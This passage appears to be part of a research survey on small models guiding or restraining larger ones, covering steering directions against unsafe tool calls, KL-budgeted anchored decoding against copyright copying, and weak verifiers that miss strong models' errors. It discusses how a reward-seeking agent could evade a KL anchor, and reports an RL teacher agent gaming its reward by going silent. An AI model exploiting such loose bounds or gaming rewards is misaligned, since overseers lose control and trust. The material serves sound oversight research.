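In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested translated directions on a safety problem. A model that can use software tools may refuse a harmful request in words but still issue the command that carries it out. They found a direction in each small model associated with unsafe commands, then fitted the map to a larger model using only harmless examples. Subtracting the direction should make unsafe commands rarer, and adding it should make them more common. The table gives the change in the share of unsafe responses, in percentage points.

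| Small model → target | Subtracting translated direction | Adding translated direction | Adding target's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | not tested | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | −7.7 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | −35.2 | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Subtraction wasn't tested on Qwen because the model made no relevant tool calls in the trials used to set the strength. The interventions changed scores on ordinary tool-use tasks by less than three points, so the reductions didn't come from breaking the models' ability to use tools.

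The size of the effect is uncertain. AI judges decided which commands were unsafe, with no human check. In an audit of 952 Llama 70B responses, two judges disagreed on 59%, and the estimated reduction for that model ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. Bonás and colleagues also built a direction after shuffling the labels that marked responses as safe or unsafe. Adding it to Llama 70B raised unsafe responses by 46.5 points, more than the real translated direction did, so the increase in that model may have little to do with what the small model represents as unsafe. This result doesn't rule out a real effect from subtracting the direction, but it is a reason for caution.

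Both *PRISM* and *VERS* also needed the larger model's activations to fit the map, and its responses to choose the steering strength. In *VERS*, the best strength for the 235B model was twice that for the 8B and 30B models, and a somewhat higher strength made the 235B model run to the token limit in 39% of attempts. Even when a small model supplies the steering direction, users still have to test the large model to find a safe strength.

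## Keeping a large model within a bounded distance of a trusted small one

The methods so far use the small model to steer the large one towards something, such as politeness or a higher score. The small model can also constrain the large one, which may generate only text that stays close enough to what the small model would generate. The KL penalty in proxy-tuning's derivation, by contrast, keeps the output close to the large model.

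*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to reduce copying from copyrighted books, which large models memorise in part and sometimes repeat word for word. The main trusted model, TinyComma 1.8B, learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text, so it should not have memorised those books. The main target model, Llama 3.1 70B, has demonstrably memorised passages from them. Both are base models with the same vocabulary.

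### Choosing each token

At every step, the software considers all the next-token distributions whose KL divergence from the trusted model's is within the current budget, and picks the one closest to the target's. The answer always has the form

output ∝ trusted^(1 − *w*) × target^*w*

where *w* is between 0 and 1. If the target's own predictions are within the budget, *w* is 1 and the target writes unaided. If no budget is left, *w* is 0 and the trusted model writes alone. Otherwise the software searches for the *w* that uses exactly the available budget.

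In this made-up example, the target has memorised a novel and the text has reached a sentence from it. The budget for this token is 0.54 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), so *w* is one half.

| Next token | Trusted model | Target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novel's next word | 1% | 90% | 23% |
| A second word | 60% | 7% | 50% |
| A third word | 39% | 3% | 27% |

Using the target's predictions unchanged would have cost 3.8 nats.

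### Spending the budget over a text

The user sets a total budget, *K*, for a text of up to a maximum length (200 tokens in the main experiments). Dividing *K* by that length gives an allowance per token, *k*. Where the two models agree, the software uses little of this allowance and carries the rest over to later tokens.

Before generation starts, the software finds the five prompt tokens with the highest log probability ratios between the target and the trusted model, and subtracts the average of those ratios from the budget. A high average suggests that the target has memorised the source of the prompt. With an allowance of 1.5 nats per token and a deduction of 6 nats, the trusted model writes the first four tokens alone. He and colleagues added this deduction because copying usually began early in a continuation. Removing it worsened the balance between copying and quality, as did preventing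 unused budget from carrying over or making the whole budget available from the start.

For models with different vocabularies, a second version uses Hayase and colleagues' conversion to bytes and applies the same procedure to each byte. An English token averages about four bytes, so keeping the same allowance per step makes the total budget about four times as large.

### What the theorem bounds

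He and colleagues prove that, for every prompt *x* and every length *T* up to the maximum,

KL( output(*y* | *x*) ‖ trusted(*y* | *x*) ) ≤ *K*

where *y* is the first *T* tokens of the text. The proof uses the fact that the divergence between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. A charge for the prompt lowers the limit by the same amount.

This makes the system satisfy a version of *near access-freeness*, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) defined in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. The definition sets a fixed limit on how far a model can diverge from a safe model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. It allows different measures of divergence, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on which one is used.

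The strictest choice is a pointwise bound, which limits the log ratio of the system's probability to the trusted model's probability to *K* for every text. No text or set of texts can then be more than *e*^*K* times as probable in the output as under the trusted model. If the trusted model would write a forbidden text with probability 10⁻⁹ and *K* is 10, the system writes it with probability at most 22,026 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 45,000.

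The theorem above bounds only the average of the log ratio over the texts the system writes. With the same numbers, an average bound allows the forbidden text a probability of up to

(10 + ln 2) / ln(10⁹) = 10.69 / 20.72 ≈ 52%.

The system could write the forbidden text about half the time, at a distance of roughly 20 nats from the trusted model, and imitate the trusted model the rest of the time, at a distance of almost zero. The average would still be about 10 nats. With *K* above 20.7, the system could write the forbidden text every time and stay within the bound.

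Vyas and colleagues show that an average bound is nearly as good as a pointwise one if the log ratio almost always stays close to its average. But the chance that the ratio strays from its average has to be added to the probability of the forbidden text. A guarantee of something like 1 in 45,000 therefore requires that chance to be tiny, which He and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish.

The algorithm is somewhat stricter than the theorem, because it keeps the sum of the token-level divergences within *K* in every text, not just on average across texts. But each of those divergences is an average over possible next tokens. In the table, with a budget of 0.54 nats, the memorised word became 23 times as probable as under the trusted model, although *e*^0.54 is about 1.7.

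He and colleagues also give a pointwise version, which caps each token's probability at *e*^*k* times its probability under the trusted model, where *k* is now the budget for that step. This would limit the probability of the memorised word in the example to 1.7%. In their tests, the pointwise version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the main one, but a worse trade-off for factual accuracy. They preferred the average bound partly because courts judge whether works are substantially similar overall, which doesn't depend on a single token. The pointwise version is much more useful for preventing a rare disaster.

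### Copying, quality and cost

To measure copying, He and colleagues gave the systems passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the original text. They measured accuracy on short biographies of 183 people, using GPT-4.1 mini to check each claim against search results. GPT-4.1 mini also rated the fluency of the continuations of the novels from 1 to 5. The table gives results for TinyComma 1.8B and Llama 3.1 70B. "Heavy overlap" means that ROUGE-1, a standard measure of shared words, exceeded 0.4.

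| System | Total budget (nats) | Continuations with heavy overlap | Longest copied run (words) | Correct claims | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | – | 0.0% | 1.7 | 9% | 3.0 |
| Anchored, *k* = 0.5 | 100 | 0.1% | 1.7 | 24% | 3.5 |
| Anchored, *k* = 1.5 | 300 | 0.1% | 1.7 | 48% | 3.9 |
| Anchored, *k* = 5 | 1,000 | 5.6% | 3.5 | 53% | 4.0 |
| Anchored, *k* = 20 | 4,000 | 24.8% | 10.6 | 54% | 4.0 |
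| Target alone | – | 27.3% | 10.7 | 52% | 4.0 |

At 300 nats, the system removed more than 99% of the measured copying above the trusted model's own level and kept most of the target's accuracy and fluency. Given a passage from Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the target alone continued with the novel's own words, while TinyComma kept repeating one sentence. The anchored system wrote a new and fairly fluent continuation with an allowance of 3 nats per token, but the copying returned at 15 nats.

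The byte-level version covered five more pairs, in which the trusted model was TinyComma or the larger Comma 7B and the targets included Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. He and colleagues compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying. Across all six pairs, 48% to 56% of the anchored systems' claims were correct. The best rival in five of the pairs was TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model. Between 37% and 49% of its claims were correct.

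Running TinyComma alongside Llama 70B added 2.6% to the computation, and generation took about 1.1 times as long. The byte-level version took 1.5 times as long as the target alone in the same byte-level software. It took 3.6 seconds to produce the first byte, compared with 0.14 seconds for the target, mostly because of the charge for the prompt. Without that charge, it took 0.19 seconds.

### How tight are these budgets?

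The measured results are much better than the guarantee. Even a pointwise bound of 300 nats would allow a text to be *e*³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, times as probable as it is under the trusted model.

The budget still restricts copying a long passage, but not necessarily a short one. Suppose the target model has memorised a 20-token sentence, and the trusted model gives each token a probability of 5%. Outputting each token with certainty uses about 3 nats, or 60 for the sentence. At 1.5 nats per token, the budget grows by 30 nats over the sentence, and the other 30 could be left over from 20 earlier tokens on which the models agreed perfectly. The system could then copy the whole sentence without exceeding its budget.

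Results on programming also suggest that the budget is loose. On HumanEval, TinyComma alone solved 1.8% of the problems, Llama 70B solved 50.6%, and the anchored system with a budget of 1.5 nats per token solved 48.8%. This makes the system useful, but nearly all of its ability comes from the model that the anchor is supposed to restrain. A budget that allows code the trusted model could hardly ever write might also allow a deliberate security flaw in that code. He and colleagues didn't test for this kind of harmful behaviour.

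A tighter budget would restrict the target more, but it can't separate the target's harmful abilities from its useful ones. At 0.5 nats per token, the share of correct claims was less than half the target's. An obscure fact produces the same signal as a memorised sentence because in both cases the target assigns a high probability to a word that is unlikely under the trusted model. He and colleagues found that accuracy rose more slowly with the budget for little-known people than for famous ones. They expect the loss of accuracy to be smaller when the trusted model is closer in ability to the target, but a model that capable may be harder to trust.

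### What the trusted model has to rule out

The bound is relative to the trusted model, so it gives little protection against anything that model is already likely to write. TinyComma is trustworthy about copying, but 91% of its claims in the biographies were unsupported, so staying close to it does not prevent false statements. The training data may also contain protected fragments, such as a famous line quoted in a blog post, and the system can reproduce these.

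A prompt can also make a bad text likely under the trusted model. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a copyrighted passage and asks the model to print it. The trusted model would comply, so the bound allows the target to comply too. They consider this reasonable for copyright, since the user supplied the text. It is a weakness for safety, because a prompt that gets the trusted model to write something dangerous also removes the protection against the target writing it.

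The budget also resets with every prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness with an arbitrarily small budget and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set. The proof uses a specially built model that reveals a little of the data in each answer, and a user who combines the answers from many prompts. It shows that the limit on each answer does not hold for a series of answers. Under a pointwise bound, for example, ten answers with budgets of 10 nats each have a combined limit of 100 nats. The proof doesn't show that ordinary models leak data this way.

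### When the trusted model only predicts trusted behaviour

TinyComma, like any base model, learned to predict text, so a larger model can stay close to its predictions of what trustworthy people would write and still differ from what those people would actually write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make a KL limit unreliable for an agent trained to maximise an imperfect reward while staying close to a model that imitates people.

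Training the imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the limit makes KL(agent ‖ imitator) small. Together they still don't bound KL(agent ‖ people). If people never take a certain action but the imitator takes it 1% of the time, an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL(agent ‖ imitator) of zero and an infinite KL(agent ‖ people).

The problem is worst in new situations, where the imitator's predictions of what people would do are uncertain. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of people's behaviour, and more to those that a shorter program can describe. Each explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts behaviour that pursues the agent's reward. If the variant's program is 10 bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of the original's weight.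 Data from before the event can't reduce this ratio, because both explanations make the same predictions until then. When the event happens, switching to the reward-seeking behaviour adds about ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, to the agent's distance from the imitator. This is added once, however long the behaviour continues.

Realistically describing the reward and the event would take more than 10 bits, but the theorem gives a penalty that doesn't depend on how carefully the people behaved. More training data helps only very slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

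Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the anchor, from which the agent could diverge by a total of up to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation. The agent learned to say nothing. The student often then said nothing too, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue once it had started. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the unmodified model's conversations above the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

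The budgets were far smaller than the 300 nats in He and colleagues' experiments, so a total that sounds strict may not be. However, training rewarded the teacher for finding ways around its anchor that used little of the budget, whereas nothing in Llama's training rewarded it for getting around TinyComma. The argument would apply more strongly to a target trying to evade its anchor. The theory also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and the experiment didn't test its claim that behaviour with nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple. The teacher's silence was also unhelpful rather than catastrophic.

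The proposed remedy is a more cautious anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible explanations of human behavior assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If one of the explanations is true, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this anchor is guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a simple collection of models where a mistake could be catastrophic.

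*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses a related idea with ordinary models. It assumes that at least *s* of several models are safe, without knowing which. The system picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average across all the models. If three models give an answer probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.3, and *s* is 2, the chance of acceptance is 0.0015 / 0.101, or about 1.5%. After *R* rejections, the system returns no answer. The system is therefore at most *R* times as likely to give any particular answer as the safe models are on average, which is a pointwise bound with *R* in place of *e*^*K*. If the models rarely agree, as may happen with a small model and a much larger one on long answers, the system will often return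 no answer.

Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers behind the KL argument, have since defended imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. This is compatible with the KL argument. An imitator running alone might make a particular mistake in about one of every 22,000 conversations, but a KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to make that mistake every time.

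## How guidance weakens as the capability gap grows

He and colleagues expected their anchored system to lose less accuracy if the trusted model were closer in ability to the target. The same should hold for a guide that pushes the target towards better answers, but most experiments use too few model sizes to test this. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the sizes of both the guide and the target but kept the method the same.

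### One method at several sizes

RAST is proxy-tuning with guides trained by reinforcement learning. The targets and untuned guides were Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tuned guides came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that had trained models of all these sizes on mathematics problems. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore compare each guided target with a directly trained model of the same size.

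The table gives the gap closed in percent, calculated from the published scores. Minerva consists of undergraduate science problems and OlympiadBench of competition mathematics.

| Test | 32B target, 1.5B guide | 32B target, 7B guide | 32B target, 14B guide | 14B target, 1.5B guide | 14B target, 7B guide | 7B target, 1.5B guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40 | 82 | 95 | 45 | 94 | 41 |
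| AIME 2024 | 38 | 54 | 62 | 55 | 123 | 31 |
| AMC 2023 | 13 | 35 | 74 | 25 | 77 | 38 |
| Minerva | 33 | 87 | 105 | 29 | 74 | 52 |
| OlympiadBench | 31 | 73 | 88 | 37 | 75 | 57 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 50 | 85 | 31 | 59 | 50 |
| Average | 27 | 63 | 85 | 37 | 84 | 45 |

For a given target, a larger guide closed more of the gap on every test. However, part of the 7B guide's advantage over the 1.5B guide may come from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues note that the prompt they used with the 1.5B guide didn't match the one in its training, which probably weakened it. This mismatch affected all of the 1.5B guide's results, so comparing them with each other is safer. On average, the 1.5B guide closed 45% of the gap with a 7B target, 37% with a 14B target and 27% with a 32B target.

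The 7B guide closed 94% of the gap on MATH500 for the 14B target but 82% for the 32B one, and its share also fell on four of the other five tests. Minerva was the exception, with a rise from 74% to 87%. (For the 1.5B guide and the 32B target, the paper prints 84% on Minerva, but its own scores give 33%.)

The 7B guide's average falls from 84% to 63%, but including AIME exaggerates the drop. Without AIME, the average falls from 76% to 65%. AIME has only 30 problems, and the guided 14B target beat the directly trained 14B model by about half a problem. The directly trained 14B model also scored lower on AIME than the directly trained 7B model, so chance probably affected these scores.

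The 7B guide raised both targets' average scores by about the same amount, 8.7 points for the 14B target and 8.4 for the 32B. It closed a smaller share of the 32B target's gap because that target had more to gain from reinforcement learning. Direct training raised its score by 13.5 points, compared with 10.2 for the 14B target.

A guide can improve a target that outperforms it. On GSM8K, the tuned 7B guide raised the 32B target's score from 93.1% to 94.4%, although the guide scored 91.9% alone.

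Ouyang and colleagues also used an 8B Llama 3.1 guide with a 70B target. The target's score rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, whose problems had appeared in the guide's training, but only from 5.9% to 7.1% on OlympiadBench. Without a directly trained 70B model for comparison, it is unknown how much of the gap the guidance closed.

### How many tokens does reinforcement learning change?

RAST assumes that reinforcement learning changes only a few tokens, mainly those that direct the reasoning, and that the changes are similar in models of different sizes. To check the first assumption, Ouyang and colleagues took 50 solutions to MATH500 problems from the trained 32B model. They fed each solution to the untrained model one token at a time and recorded whether its most likely next token matched the one in the solution. They call the share of matches the *path coverage rate*.

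The two models agreed on 95.2% of tokens at 32B, 95.6% at 14B and 96.0% at 7B. Solutions from the trained 32B model averaged about 660 tokens, so the two models would disagree on roughly 30 tokens per solution. Many of the disagreements were at words that began a check, a new approach or a return to an earlier step.

This test favors the untrained model, which at each step only has to continue the trained model's text. It also doesn't show that training changes the same tokens at every size. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues compared the direction of the logit offsets from models of different sizes on the same text. Guidance closed more of the gap when the offsets were more alike, although the comparison covered only a few pairs of models.

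*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the models' whole sets of next-token probabilities instead of only their first choices. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions with the SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5 32B, and at more than 83% with DAPO, a less restrictive form of reinforcement learning. Supervised training changed the probabilities at many more positions, so RAST's premise may not hold for guides that learned by imitating worked answers.

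The few changed tokens had a large effect on accuracy. When the Qwen team inserted a small share of the trained model's tokens into the untrained model's solutions, accuracy rose towards that of the trained model. Inserting a similarly small number of the untrained model's tokens into the trained model's solutions wiped out the gains from training. A guide that changes only a few tokens can therefore help a lot or do as much harm, depending on which tokens it chooses.

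### Proxy-tuning's gap, task by task

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning with only one size of guide, but on a wider range of tasks. On average, the chat guide closed almost the same share of the gap at 13B (91%) and 70B (88%), but the results on individual tests vary much more. The table breaks this down by test, using Liu and colleagues' published scores.

| Test | Gap closed, 13B | Gap closed, 70B | Points gained by guidance, 13B → 70B | Points gained by direct tuning, 13B → 70B |
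|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 95% | 97% | 81.3 → 84.3 | 85.2 → 86.7 |
| ToxiGen | 100% | 100% | 70.3 → 67.4 | 70.4 → 67.4 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 105% | 121% | 32.9 → 31.2 | 31.3 → 25.7 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 82% | 65% | 18.8 → 16.9 | 23.0 → 26.0 |
| GSM, chat guide | 77% | 53% | 19.8 → 22.4 | 25.8 → 42.2 |
| GSM, arithmetic guide | 84% | 76% | 37.3 → 44.3 | 44.4 → 58.3 |
| TriviaQA | 84% | 98% | 19.1 → 17.5 | 22.7 → 17.9 |
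| CodexEval | 71% | 32% | 32.0 → 8.7 | 44.9 → 27.2 |
| DS-1000 | 54% | 28% | 16.6 → 6.7 | 30.7 → 23.7 |

The published averages cover the first five rows. Guidance with the chat model closed much less of the gap at 70B on arithmetic and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but a rise from 105% to 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA offset most of the decline. Without that test, the average falls from 88% to 79%. ToxiGen also keeps the average high because it was at its ceiling at both sizes.

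The declines have different causes. On GSM, guidance added more points to the larger target's score, but the gain from direct tuning grew faster. On the programming tests, the guide's contribution shrank, probably because the 70B base model already had much of the coding guide's skill.

The share of the gap that guidance closes depends on how well the large model was tuned as well as on how well the guide worked. On TriviaQA, guidance closed 98% of the gap to full tuning, which seems to contradict the pattern, but full tuning worked poorly at 70B. The same model reached 75.3% with LoRA, and guidance closed 58% of the gap to that score.

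### When the target chooses better than its guide

A made-up example shows how the same guide can help a weak target and harm a strong one. Suppose that solving a problem depends on ten *contested choices*, steps where both a right token and a wrong one are plausible. The guide picks the right token 70% of the time, and its choice always goes into the text. The choices are independent, and one mistake makes the solution wrong.

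| Target's accuracy per choice | Target alone, all ten right | Guide chooses, all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1% | 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% |
| 85% | 0.85¹⁰ = 19.7% | 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% |

With the guide, the weaker target is almost 30 times as likely to solve the problem as it is alone, while the stronger target is only a seventh as likely. The effect depends on how often the guide is right at the steps where it intervenes, which may not be clear from its overall accuracy. Lowering the intervention rate limits the damage but doesn't make the guide right more often.

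A logit offset is gentler because it adds to the target's preference instead of replacing it. Suppose the stronger target gives the right token a probability of 85% at every contested choice, and the guide prefers the right token 70% of the time. An offset that matches the guide's reliability multiplies the odds of its preferred token by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. This raises the probability of the right token to 93% when the guide is right and lowers it to 71% when the guide is wrong. The average is 86%, slightly better than the target alone.

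Doubling the strength of the offset changes the two probabilities to 97% and 51%, and the average drops to 83%. So a weaker guide can still help a stronger target, as the 7B guide did on GSM8K, if its influence matches its reliability and the two models make different mistakes. A guide that is overconfident or steers too strongly makes the target worse. The right strength depends on the task, because a guide that is reliable at arithmetic may be unreliable at geometry.

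Real choices aren't independent either. A model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another, but it may also correct the first. The example therefore shows how guidance can become harmful, but not how large the gap must be for that to happen.

### Why style transfers more easily

Guidance on style may avoid this problem because choosing the right style often takes little ability. A 7B chat model can choose a polite opening or refuse to repeat an insult as reliably as a 70B one. If the guide is right on 98% of such choices, it remains useful even when the target is far better at mathematics. This would explain why the share of the gap closed stayed near 100% on AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen.

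Those tests may also be too easy to reveal a decline. On AlpacaFarm, both the guided and the directly tuned 70B models won about nine comparisons in ten. On the harder AlpacaEval 2, GenARM's 7B guide closed only about 70% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, although LLMdoctor's 7B guide matched direct tuning.

Preferences can also depend on knowledge. A small model can easily judge which of two medical answers is more polite, but judging which is more helpful may require knowing whether the advice is correct. Without that knowledge, a small guide would rely on features it can detect, such as length, confidence or layout, and might steer a capable target towards answers that only look better.

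### Judging a stronger model's answers

Some guides rank or filter finished answers, so they need to recognise mistakes rather than avoid making them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how this ability changes with the model that wrote the answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in language, and judged the others' answers. The judging model, or *verifier*, wrote out its reasoning and then declared the answer correct or incorrect, without seeing the official solution.

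Verifiers accepted most correct answers regardless of which model generated them, and nearly all of those from the strongest models. But they caught fewer errors as the generating models got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3 32B's. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on questions that every one of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference didn't arise simply because strong models fail only on very hard questions.

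Suppose a target model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong answers, about 82% of the accepted answers are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, about 63% are correct, which is barely better than the 60% without a verifier.

The reason seems to be that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger ones tend to make an early error and then reason from it consistently, which produces a wrong answer that looks sound. In an automatic check of the answers, obvious mistakes became less common as the models improved.

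Verifiers also often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so judging was not always easier than answering. When they rejected a correct answer to one of the hardest problems, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

As a verifier, GPT-4o improved the results of weak and middling models more than Qwen2.5 7B did. With strong models, the difference shrank because both verifiers missed most errors, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65% as verifiers became more capable.

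These verifiers were general-purpose models giving yes-or-no verdicts. A specially trained reward model might do better, and best-of-N selection only requires it to rank a good answer above a bad one. But like these verifiers, it would have fewer obvious mistakes to detect as the target model improved.

### Continuing from another model's reasoning

Even a guide with good judgement helps only if the target uses what the guide adds to the text. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested how 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters continued from reasoning they wouldn't have written themselves.

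Li and Goyal's *recoverability* test used problems that a model could already solve. They cut off the model's reasoning, inserted a passage from its reasoning about a different problem, and let it continue. The passage was a fifth as long as that other reasoning. On mathematics problems that all the models normally solved every time, the models still answered correctly 74.9% of the time on average.

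Stronger models didn't recover from interruptions more reliably. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest ordinary score in mathematics (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3 1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Interruptions at the start reduced recovery most, probably because models usually restate the problem in their first paragraph. Keeping that paragraph raised recovery above 83.5% for all but two models.

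The *guidability* test used problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. Li and Goyal started the model's reasoning with 20% to 80% of the text of a stronger model's solution. They tested only the ten weaker models, since the other five could already solve too many of the problems. None of the ten solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems they had in common. They did better on programming, where the best solved 47.3%.

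When Li and Goyal instead chose the math problems separately for each model, the average success rate was 26.7%. But 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the right answer, and the models sometimes replaced it with a wrong one.

In the guidability test, a stronger model helped a weaker one, so the test can't show how a strong target would respond to a weak guide's steps. The recoverability results are more relevant because they show that a capable target doesn't always ignore bad input. However, the inserted passages were long and unrelated to the problem. A guide that changes one token at a time gives the target less to recover from, although a subtle mistake may be harder to notice than a change of subject.

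The ability to recover also depends on training. In a controlled experiment, Li and Goyal trained 1.5B and 3B models on solutions from three teachers. The models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B inherited its poor recovery, even though all the solutions were correct. Reinforcement learning then improved their recovery by 15 to 29 points.

### Separating size, skill and training distribution

Parameter count, skill at the task and training distribution (the kind of text a model has learned from) usually change together, but they can affect guidance differently. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, has more than twice the parameters of Qwen3 32B, yet it missed most of the smaller model's mistakes.

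*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for telling the three apart. It uses the same signal as proxy-tuning, the log ratio between a tuned and an untuned guide, but trains the target on it instead of adding it during decoding. The target generated its own solutions, and training raised the probability of tokens where the log ratio was high.

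The table shows scores on eight mathematics competitions. The last column is the target's gain divided by the tuned guide's gain over the untuned guide. Unlike the gap closed, this ratio can be computed without a directly tuned target.

| Tuned guide | Untuned guide | Target | Target's score before | Gain (points) | Share of guide's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | 8.9 | +16.1 | 99% |
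| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | 17.8 | +13.7 | 84% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | +9.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | +26.8 | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8 | −1.7 | −6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8 | +6.7 | 15% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the 1.7B guide's effect weakened as the target grew. The 4B guide passed on its whole gain to the 8B target, which had twice as many parameters but almost the same score before training. This suggests that size differences matter less when skill is similar. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.7B guide helped the 4B target considerably more than the 8B target, even though the two started out almost equal.

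The Qwen2.5 results show the effect of training distribution. The 7B target was much weaker than its 4B guide at these problems, so it had room to improve, but training on the guide's signal made it slightly worse. Replacing only the untuned guide with a model from the target's own family turned the loss into a gain. But guidance can still transfer between families. A pair of guides built on Qwen2.5 raised the Qwen3 8B target's score by 32 points, and at decoding time Zhang and colleagues' Qwen-based guide improved targets from three other families. The KL divergence between the untuned guide and the target didn't predict which combinations would work.

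Wu and colleagues also used pairs that differed in size but not in tuning, much as contrastive decoding does. When they subtracted Qwen3 1.7B from Qwen3 4B and trained the 8B target on the difference, the target gained only 3.4 points. Two other pairs produced no gain. They conclude that differences from scale alone transfer poorly. In those two pairs, however, the larger model was only about one point better than the smaller one, so there was little improvement to transfer.

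A guide can be useful in training even when it is less skilled than the target. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B target that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, using a 1.5B guide that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Imitating the guide lowered the target's score to about 50%, but training on the difference between the tuned and untuned guides raised it to 63.1%. A 4B target from another family rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Imitation passes on the guide's limitations along with its improvement, while using the difference removes much of the guide's original behavior.

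The signal became less reliable on text unfamiliar to the guides. As in contrastive decoding, the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large without meaning much. Feng and colleagues think this is why training a 1.7B target on the first 2,000 tokens of its solutions worked better than using the first 6,000 (48.8% against 45.6% on AIME). Later parts of a long solution are more likely to differ from anything the guides would write.

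These results may not carry over fully to decoding. Training can adjust how the target begins a solution and each later step, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the initial model. But a decoding-time guide also has to condition on the text the target generates. If a more capable target's reasoning is unlike anything in the small models' training data, the offset could become unreliable even at steps the small models would handle correctly in their own text.

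### Predicting a large model from a small one

Some guidance may transfer across large gaps, partly because training data often affects small and large models in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets, then measured how well each model predicted the text of six tests. Datasets that led to better predictions from a model with 57 million parameters generally did the same for one with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train.

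The small models could predict this even for tasks they couldn't do. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, some did no better than guessing, but changes in the probability they gave the test text still matched the changes in the large model. As with Razin and colleagues' route-checking model, small shifts in a model's probabilities can be informative even when its answers are useless.

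The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and trained with 370 times less computation than the largest, were poorer predictors on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test factual question answering. The largest model was far smaller than the targets in proxy-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern holds from 7 to 70 billion parameters or beyond.

Predicting which dataset will help on average is also easier than steering, because a guide has to shift the right token at a particular step. The agreement was less consistent on individual test examples. It was strong for most HellaSwag questions but considerably weaker for many SQuAD questions.

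## What small-model guidance offers scalable oversight

Weak judges miss more of a model's mistakes as the model gets stronger, which is the central difficulty in scalable oversight. People can normally check an AI system's work because they know what good work looks like. Once the system outperforms them, they would like its help checking its work, but they can rely on that help only if someone has already checked the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this a dependency trap in *Confirmation bias*.

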